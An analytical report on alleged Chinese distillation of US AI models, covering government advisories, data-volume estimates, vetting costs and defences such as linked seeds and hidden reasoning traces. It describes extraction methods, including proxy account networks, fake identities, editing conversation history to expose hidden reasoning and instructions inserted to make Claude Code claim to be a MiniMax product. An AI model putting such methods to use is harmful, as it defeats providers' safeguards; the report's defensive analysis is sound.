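| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot used 18 American models. The federal agencies also said that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

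The DeepSeek entry names models that came out too late to have been used in training the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 or GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates that DeepSeek issued under the same names, but the difference matters because the original R1 was the version that alarmed American investors and politicians. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they did not estimate that cost.

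Other claims in the advisory are inferences. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, is consistent with this cautious wording. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that none of the government documents instructed companies to distil American models.

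According to KEYT, the agencies also inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They may have classified evidence for this, but their published argument treats how much data the companies collected as evidence of how much it helped them, which is a separate question.

### The responses from China

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese government responded within a day. Its Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if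 Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The Ministry of Commerce had taken a similar position in the summer, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but it would be odd to defend companies that had not distilled American models by arguing that distillation is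 common.

Chinese officials were less absolute in private. An American official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

The charge of a double standard has some support. Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, quotes Elon Musk's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, and when pressed for a yes he answered, "Partly." xAI's own model, Grok, is on the agencies' list of victims. Lambert adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

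Lambert objects to how some Chinese companies got the data. He would use "jailbreaking" or "abuse" for faking identities and tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning, whatever the distiller does with the text. He fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will lead lawmakers to restrict an ordinary research method. The distinction between distillation and these abuses also matters legally, because distillation isn't illegal in itself and the American companies' complaint rests mainly on their terms of service.

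### How much data a distiller needs

Published training datasets give the best indication of how much data is involved. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, an RLHF Book lecture, compares three well-known ones.

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens (approximate) | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
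| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

The number of prompts hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the examples became about 17 times longer, probably because of reasoning traces. OpenThoughts 3 is a reasoning dataset, and a worked solution can run to thousands of tokens. Olmo 3, a more recent open model, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert considers ten times that amount very reasonable.

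Early experiments with reasoning used far less data. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an already capable Alibaba model. A set that small can teach a strong model to lay out its working differently, but probably can't give it much new knowledge. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

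DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were a small experiment by these standards, about an eighth of the number of prompts in OpenThoughts 3. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were much larger. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

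That estimate could overstate the amount of useful data. An AI agent may need 50 exchanges to repair a program, and the whole session then makes one training example. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would yield 260,000 examples, before it discarded the failures. The estimate also covers only the traffic that Anthropic detected on its own models, so the companies may have collected more.

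More data from a better teacher doesn't always help, either. Researchers have often found that one teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. In *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Lambert says that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model they hadn't expected often worked best. Older teachers also remain useful. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write plans for teams of AI agents. They then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. A developer that withholds its newest model therefore still leaves rivals with something worth distilling.

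Lambert says that a typical dataset for supervised fine-tuning has around a million prompts with high-quality answers, and that good prompts are now often harder to find than the answers are to get. Prompts that come with a working software environment for an agent to practise in are especially hard to find. This may explain why distillers ask Claude for tasks as well as solutions.

### How much distillation contributes

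The American government has made the strongest claims about distillation's importance. In the September advisory, the agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The NSA said in its announcement that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the high costs of research, computing power and electricity (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

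In April, the White House had made a more modest claim about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it doesn't let foreign companies replicate the full capabilities of American models but does let them sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The day before that report, Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gave senators a similarly measured account. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but is unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason they can follow American companies so closely. It can speed up or replace some phases of development, mainly making training data, but it can't be used to steal a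 whole model. She also warned against focusing on distillation and neglecting other leaks. Restricting API customers would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.

Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking because of changes in how models are trained. Distilled examples matter most in supervised fine-tuning, which once accounted for most of the improvement a model made after pretraining. Developers now get a larger share of that improvement from reinforcement learning, where the student model has to learn from its own attempts. He accepts that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader but thinks it did so on too small a scale to have had a substantial effect, and he doubts that anyone could afford to use a model as expensive as Fable 5 for large-scale grading.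 He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have improved Kimi K3 much. Distillation can still save a developer a good deal of time in an unfamiliar field, in his view. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Answers from one of those models would give a rival its first set of worked examples, but the rival would still have a lot of training to do.

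*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Its author calls synthetic data from frontier models a fantastic way to start a student model off in reasoning, but doesn't think losing it would massively hamper Chinese labs.

Lambert has a stake, since the Olmo models he worked on are partly distilled from closed models and a crackdown on distillation could affect researchers like him. He also has experience building such models and gives figures that others can check. Anthropic wrote in February that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has seen the traffic, which Lambert hasn't, but it can't see what the three companies did with the answers.

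The companies' behaviour is evidence that they valued the data. MiniMax moved half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that it expected much better answers and that the work was a priority. But data can be worth collecting without being decisive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. A company would find that worthwhile even if it saved only a few weeks.

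Part of the disagreement is over what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer that uses GPT to make examples for a small program that converts PDFs into clean text. The program then converts a great many documents, and the developer trains a new model on them. An official who considers that model "distilled from GPT" will find distillation almost everywhere. A better measure would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's data and compare the results. Only the companies could do this for their largest models, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

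Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, two policy researchers, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" but still want the US government to sanction the companies responsible. They argue that the campaigns cost the distillers almost nothing compared with what they gained, even on conservative estimates of the benefit, and that detecting them without imposing consequences invites more. This is a reasonable case for some penalty but a weaker one for the severe penalties they propose, such as cutting a company off from American technology, because the harm from those penalties has to be weighed against a benefit that nobody has measured.

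They also suggest that distillation leads Americans to overestimate China by making its companies look more independent than they are. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has argued that if Chinese companies rely on distillation to stay close to the frontier, they may never learn the techniques they would need to overtake it, and that cutting them off could force them to learn. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he predicts that losing access permanently would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent labs such as Moonshot and least by large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

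## What vetting does to a distillation campaign

Vetting hinders a distillation campaign mainly by limiting the supply of accounts. When the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation in February were collecting their data, Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China and banned their accounts as it found them. The companies kept going because they could easily get new accounts. Whether a stricter check would have stopped them depends on how much money and effort it takes to pass, and on how much data a distiller can collect before the provider closes an account.

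### How distillers replace lost accounts

Proxy services pass each customer's request through one of their own accounts, so the provider sees only the proxy's account. Anthropic found that such services spread their traffic over its API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The network also mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

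US officials describe the same practice. A White House memo in April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the proxies "transfer stations" and reports that distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Closing accounts one at a time therefore takes effort from the provider but does little to hinder the distiller.

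Anthropic said fraudsters most often set up accounts through its routes for education, start-ups and security research, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Schemes that offer better terms to people with a deserving purpose attract false claims unless someone checks them, and this includes trusted-access programmes for security work.

### The cost of an identity

The February campaigns made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. Suppose Anthropic had required a different verified person behind each account, and the distillers had paid strangers an assumed $100 apiece to lend a passport and take the selfie. The identities would have cost $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange.

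That expense is noticeable but probably not prohibitive for a company that trains large models and values the data. Lambert estimated that the two largest campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the data would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million, so the identities would have added 60% to 160% to the cost.

The calculation depends heavily on how much each account can collect. If a campaign needs $E$ exchanges, each account makes $m$ of them before the provider closes it, and an identity costs $c$, then

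$$\text{cost of identities} = c \times \frac{E}{m}$$

With 16 million exchanges and $100 per identity, the cost varies as follows.

| Exchanges per account | Accounts needed | Cost of identities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160,000 | $16 million |
| 667 | 24,000 | $2.4 million |
| 5,000 | 3,200 | $320,000 |

The average of 667 exchanges per account may reflect how cheap accounts were rather than a limit on each account's use. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, each account averaged more than 3,400 exchanges, and verifying them all would have cost Moonshot less than $100,000. Other distillers would presumably also send more traffic through each account if accounts became expensive. So without faster detection or a cap on each account's usage, $2.4 million is probably an overestimate.

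An identity check and a quick ban are each fairly weak alone but much stronger together. By October 2026 Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's announcement. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day. At that pace, an account that survived for two hours would yield about two exchanges, and a $100 identity would add about $50 to the cost of each. The distiller could send requests much faster, but a new account that immediately runs at its maximum rate is one of the warning signs in the advisory.

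The estimate also assumes that each identity works only once and that the distiller pays its full cost. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, but the same person could verify another account with a different provider. A proxy service can also recover the cost from its ordinary customers. If distillation makes up a tenth of a network's traffic, the distiller may pay only about a tenth of the cost of the identities.

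An identity check still lets a distiller recruit from a very large pool of strangers, while a contract-only list removes that pool. If a provider signs 300 organisations and no others, a distiller can't buy another account or replace a banned one, so it would have to work through an existing member. At the Alibaba campaign's average rate of 640,000 exchanges a day, a campaign as large as February's would take 25 days through one member. That volume would be hard to explain if the member had applied as a small penetration-testing firm.

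This result holds only if the members keep the answers to themselves, the list stays short, and the provider doesn't sell the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic's programmes fail the last condition for most kinds of work because Fable, which anyone can buy, is the same model as Mythos. They also partly fail the second, since the lowest cyber tier accepts individuals and has no default limit on users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber comes closer to meeting the conditions because only specially approved customers can use it, but a rival that wants ordinary programming answers can get them from GPT-6.2 Astra.

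### Detection on a short list

A short customer list also makes it easier to tell distillers from honest customers. Suppose distillers control 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts, and the provider has a test that catches 90% of distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The test flags 900 distillers' accounts and 990 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent. The provider can't investigate nearly 1,900 accounts by hand every time it runs the test, and many of the account holders' names may be false.

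On a list of 300 members with one distiller among them, the same test would wrongly flag about three. The provider has a contact, a contract and a description of the intended work for each member, so its staff could ask the flagged members about their usage. It could also use a more sensitive test that wrongly flags 5% of honest members, which would require about 15 such conversations.

But some of the best clues depend on the distiller using many accounts. Anthropic traced DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, and it treats near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts as typical of distillation. A distiller working through a single approved customer would leave only heavy, repetitive traffic, which a bank also produces when it uses Mythos to scan every file in its software.

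Wrongly banning a vetted customer also does more harm than wrongly banning an ordinary one, who can usually switch to another model. A power company that loses Mythos in the middle of an attack may have no equally capable replacement, and other people depend on its defences. The provider should therefore investigate before it cuts off a vetted customer, even though the customer could keep collecting data in the meantime.

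Anthropic's filter against distillation wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to 许. At that rate, a member that sends 50,000 honest requests a day could lose up to 50 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also affects honest customers, who pay for requests the filter blocks by mistake.

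Verified names could also help providers warn each other. The advisory recommends that AI developers, cloud companies and API resellers compare what they see, because a distiller may use several of them at once. Providers can share little about throwaway accounts beyond technical traces such as network addresses, which a proxy can change, whereas a verified company name lasts longer. But SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for this exchange, and that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

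### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

The advisory also recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect but haven't closed, so that a distiller gains less from the data. According to SecureWorld, the altered responses could use shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would move to another account. The agencies do want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

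It is less clear how certain a provider must be before it gives worse answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the advice as covering "high-confidence" malicious requests, while the advisory's summary refers only to "suspected" attempts. In the example of 100,000 accounts, a provider that acted on every flag would give worse answers to 990 honest customers to reach 900 distillers.

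The Next Web objects that those customers would have no way of knowing they were getting shallower reasoning. A customer whose account is closed can complain or go elsewhere, but these customers may release worse software and blame their own programmers. SecureWorld adds that any honest customer that uses a model heavily may now wonder whether its answers have been made worse on purpose, because the advice is public. A researcher who tests models without registering as an evaluator might also publish scores that are too low.

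The secrecy may not last long against distillers, its intended targets. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillers already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures of this kind. A large distiller that measures its data quality every day is more likely than an ordinary business to notice a small decline.

Silent degradation seems a particularly bad choice for vetted customers. A provider with 300 known members can contact any member it is worried about, so it has little need for secrecy. If it secretly weakens its answers to an honest security team, the team may miss a flaw in a hospital's or power company's systems and believe the code is safe. The advice makes more sense for the open API, where the provider often doesn't know who the customer is and a banned customer soon returns under another name.

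### Experiments with altered answers

Experiments give some idea of whether altered answers would hurt a distiller. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering answers as a defence. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then trained a smaller Qwen model on each altered set of answers. Three of the defences used another model to paraphrase the answers, with increasing freedom. Three more made 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the working and left only the result.

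Jiang then tested each student on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and open-ended conversation (MT-Bench, marked from 1 to 10 by another model). Jiang also ran the altered teacher answers through the same tests to see what an honest customer would lose. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each defence.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Average loss for honest customers |
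|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Only one of the 27 results (nine defences on three tests) shows a large effect. Removing the working cut the student's mathematics score by more than half. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93% of the score it got with no defence. Most of these small differences could be chance, because the standard error on the mathematics test, with 500 questions and a score near 68%, is about two percentage points.

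These results count against the milder forms of the agencies' advice. Changing an answer's style or using a different correct line of reasoning resembles paraphrasing, which did nothing to protect the teacher and made its code slightly worse for honest customers. Jiang argues that an answer is still good training material if it stays correct and keeps its meaning. Shallower reasoning might do more because it removes information needed to train the student, but honest customers want that information too.

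However, Jiang measured each defence by comparing the student with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the same model before distillation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 10,000 answers taught it. The student was already a capable model, and if the answers taught it very little, the defences would have looked useless however well they worked.

The one strong result is also hard to interpret. Jiang's software removed the working after the teacher had solved the problems, which should not have made correct answers wrong, yet the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The software may often have lost the answer along with the working, in which case the student was learning from bad data as well as shorter data. A commercial provider that hides the reasoning trace but returns the full answer would harm its customers much less than the 31.1% suggests.

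Jiang also tested only the simplest attacker, who asks each question once and trains on every answer. A more careful distiller could check mathematical answers with a program and discard the wrong ones, so deliberate errors would probably protect even less in practice. But the teacher and student came from the same family of models, and a defence might work better when they differ more.

### A defence aimed at many accounts

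*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which makes extra accounts less useful without changing the quality of each customer's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Normally every request gets a new seed. In this method, the provider groups requests by meaning, counts each account's requests in each group, and derives the seed from the group and the count.

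If two accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, both requests get the same seed, so similar questions tend to produce similar answers. The seed changes with every request within an account, so an ordinary customer sees the same variety as before. But a distiller that combines the answers from 50 accounts gets many near-duplicates.

The mathematics is clearest for a model that takes no prompt. If $K$ accounts make $T$ requests each, ordinary sampling gives the distiller $KT$ independent examples, and the bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and its true error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. If all accounts receive the same sequence of outputs, the distiller has only $T$ different examples, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times ($\sqrt{50}$) as large as under ordinary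 sampling.

With prompts, the main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of groups the distiller's questions fall into. The defence therefore works well only when the distiller has many more accounts than topics. For a network with 24,000 accounts and questions in 1,000 groups, the bound would be about five times wider. If its questions covered 24,000 groups, this term would put it at no disadvantage.

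Diao and colleagues tested the defence with a large Qwen model as the teacher and three smaller models as students. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.6% to 73.4%. With the defence, the score rose to 62.7%. Across five combinations of student and test, the students kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement they made without the defence. This percentage is more useful than Jiang's measure because it leaves out what the student already knew.

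The set-up probably favoured the defence. The researchers added nine rephrasings of each original prompt, so many questions had nearly the same meaning. A distiller who sent a wide variety of questions once each would give the method fewer similar questions to use. The method also depends on sorting the questions correctly and linking the random numbers closely. In a separate test with image models, full-strength linking raised a measure of the student's error from 8.5 to 29.8. With 70% of requests sorted correctly and a weaker link, the error rose only to 9.2.

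A distiller who worked out the groups could also send all its similar questions through one account, where every answer is independent. That would raise the account's traffic and make the account easier to notice. An identity check creates much the same pressure. The method should add most to a public model such as Fable, which a rival may reach through thousands of accounts, and little to a contract-only model, where a distiller has only a few.

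Linked seeds would also disadvantage some honest users. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who query a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, and suggest that providers offer them approved access without the linked seeds. The provider would then have to check who the researchers are.

### Protecting the reasoning trace

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting the reasoning trace, and both have tested how much it helps a distiller. Anthropic trained one student on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许. OpenAI also found that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries in programming and defensive security work. A rival that gets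 only summaries can therefore still train a useful model, but it will score several points lower.

Several of Anthropic's new defences limit what a customer can do with the trace. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, a technique distillers had used to get at the hidden reasoning. Older models can't read newer models' traces, and only the organisation that made a request to Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting trace. The rule about account age works a little like vetting, because a proxy network's replacement accounts are always new. It may also make older accounts more valuable to buy or steal.

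Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The difference matters because distillers can still save ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises.

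OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. In its own attack tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The two models came out within months of each other, so much of the weakness was apparently fixable. But the 0.2% figure covers only the techniques that OpenAI's testers tried, and outside distillers will look for others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who got models to reproduce their protected reasoning without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and disclosed the campaign on 30 September.

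O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. When an AI agent starts to ignore its instructions, the first sign is often in its reasoning trace, and a customer who can't see the trace may stop the agent too late. Hiding traces is therefore a real drawback, particularly for companies that let agents work unattended. Vetting could reduce the problem, since a provider might show full traces to a few customers it trusts, but those customers would then have the best training data for distillation.

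These defences work without a customer list, so they can serve as an alternative to vetting as well as complement it. A provider that can block nearly all extraction of reasoning from a public model has less reason to restrict that model for fear of copying. But both approaches face a commercial obstacle. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. Anthropic warned that distillers can switch to other developers' models if those aren't defended. A strict customer list at one company has the same limitation.

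### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public while restricting access to Mythos 5. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot, a Chinese rival, "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. The agencies do not list any Mythos model among those distilled by the six companies they accuse. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether restricting access prevents distillation, but the two models were too similar and the published evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion.

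Moonshot would have had little time to copy Fable 5 before releasing Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, took it offline on 12 June because of the export-control directive, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to CSET. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of the 37 days before that. The White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Fable by 24 July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). CyberScoop dates an accusation by Michael Kratsios to June, which is hard to reconcile with K3's release in July.

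Mythos 5 was much harder to get in the same weeks. It was offline from 12 June until 26 June, when Lutnick's letter restored it to approved US organisations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that even some government users had lost access.

At the rate of the Alibaba campaign, a distiller could have made about 11.5 million exchanges in eighteen days. Training on them in time would have been harder. A distiller that finished collecting on 12 June had nearly five weeks to train and test its model, while one that started on 1 July had about two. Either could probably have added Fable's answers to a late stage of training, but not built a model around them. This fits Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to have improved K3 much. The agencies give no dates or volumes for the Fable data, so "significant" could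 mean a large collection or a small one that they think was important. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation.

If the accusation is true, it shows that a public release can expose a new model to distillation within weeks, even from a country where the provider doesn't sell it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the restriction protected Mythos. Fable gives nearly the same answers as Mythos on most of the work that Moonshot allegedly wanted it for, such as software engineering, so Moonshot had little reason to seek access to the restricted version. Mythos may also be missing from the agencies' list because they didn't detect its distillation or chose not to disclose it.

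The two months before Fable's release are slightly more informative. From 7 April to 9 June, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and no model of that class was public. A rival that wanted Mythos Preview's answers had to get them from one of those organisations or use a weaker model. The agencies' list includes many weaker models from that period and earlier, but not Mythos Preview. This is consistent with the restriction having worked, but also with a leak having gone unnoticed.

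A comparison of what Kimi K3 and Fable can do would be better evidence. If K3 came close to Fable in ordinary programming but stayed far behind Mythos in writing exploits, where Fable's filters intervene, the restriction might explain part of the difference. Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking skills, and that explanation would have to be ruled out. Other Chinese developers have shown an interest in these skills. Anthropic says Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The agencies' list for Z.AI names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were both on general sale.

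## Approved customers as a channel for distillation

A rival that can't become an approved customer can try to get the model's answers from a company that is one. That company has a real name, a signed contract and good reason to use the model heavily. Measures against fraudulent accounts don't help, because the provider is sending answers to a real customer that has paid for them.

Suppose a software company makes 100,000 calls a day to a restricted model for its ordinary work. In 160 days it receives 16 million answers through one account. Anthropic counted the same number across the three distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, which needed 24,000 accounts. If the company saves the answers, it has a large stock of training material without having sent any unusual requests.

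Most of those answers would concern one company's software, so they would be less useful for distillation than answers to questions chosen for that purpose. But the company could add such questions to its normal traffic. An extra 5,000 a day would raise its volume by only 5% and produce 1.2 million answers in 240 days, about as many as the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts 3 contains.

There is no publicly known case of a vetted member of Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted programmes passing a model's answers to a rival. Most known cases of distillation involve models on general sale, and some possible routes have no documented cases.

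### Customers that train their own models

Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. This is the best-known admission of distillation by a Western company, and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called it perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. The published exchange doesn't show which models xAI used, how much text it collected, or whether it used an ordinary customer account.

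Lambert wrote in Interconnects that xAI is probably the largest and most successful company willing to distil its competitors' models. He thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely done some distillation from Claude, GPT or Gemini. This is an insider's estimate, and it includes his own former team. He adds that providers have largely not enforced their ban on competing models. Before the recent action against Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts.

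Some Chinese researchers have been equally open about distillation. In April 2025 an Alibaba team published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, according to AsiaOne. The team refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.

Some approved customers for restricted models are AI developers. Google and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing at its launch, and both train models that compete with Claude. Nothing suggests that either has trained on Mythos's answers, and both would risk a valuable commercial relationship by doing so. But unlike most banks and power companies, they have the computing power and expertise to train on them effectively.

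### Trade in conversation logs

A customer can help others distill a model by selling or publishing its records of using it. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes this as a possible business for the Chinese proxy services that resell access to Claude. Every request leaves a full copy of the prompt, the answer and any use of software tools on the proxy's server. Records from programming agents are especially useful for training because they contain long chains of work on real software and signs of which results a human accepted.

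Several Chinese developers say the proxies make more money from these logs than from reselling access. Qian could not verify whether operators systematically collect and sell them, or to whom. Datasets of reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 circulate on Hugging Face, but it is unclear where the text came from. Qian's claim that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets" is stronger than this evidence supports. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, treats purchased conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks.

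Logs from a proxy may not come from the advertised model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA centre, who found that operators often substituted cheaper models. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00% on a medical test, against 83.82% for the official service. A distiller who trained on such logs could copy a weak model. Logs from an approved company that deals directly with the provider would be more reliable, so they would probably be worth more.

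No approved company is publicly known to have sold its logs. A company could also lose control of its logs unintentionally, for instance by hiring an outside firm to grade the model's answers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that a determined Chinese developer could obtain data through labelling firms in third countries. Such a firm has a normal reason to hold many prompts and answers. The model's provider would see only its approved customer's traffic, which would look the same whether or not the labelling firm kept a copy.

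### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many companies buy access to models from an aggregator, which offers several developers' models through one account. Qian distinguishes lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter, which operate under open agreements with the developers and charge standard rates, from proxies built for evasion. The two are technically the same, since both receive a customer's request, forward it and return the answer.

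Distillation through an aggregator is difficult for the developer to recognise. A very high volume of requests on unrelated subjects is normal for an aggregator with thousands of customers. If the aggregator doesn't pass on an identifier for each one, the developer can't tell whether 200,000 mathematics questions came from one customer or from 10,000.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list cloud providers and aggregators among the routes that Chinese companies have used for distillation. They say aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata", which is information about who sent a request and from where. An honest aggregator might remove the same information to protect its customers' privacy or to stop the model's developer from poaching them.

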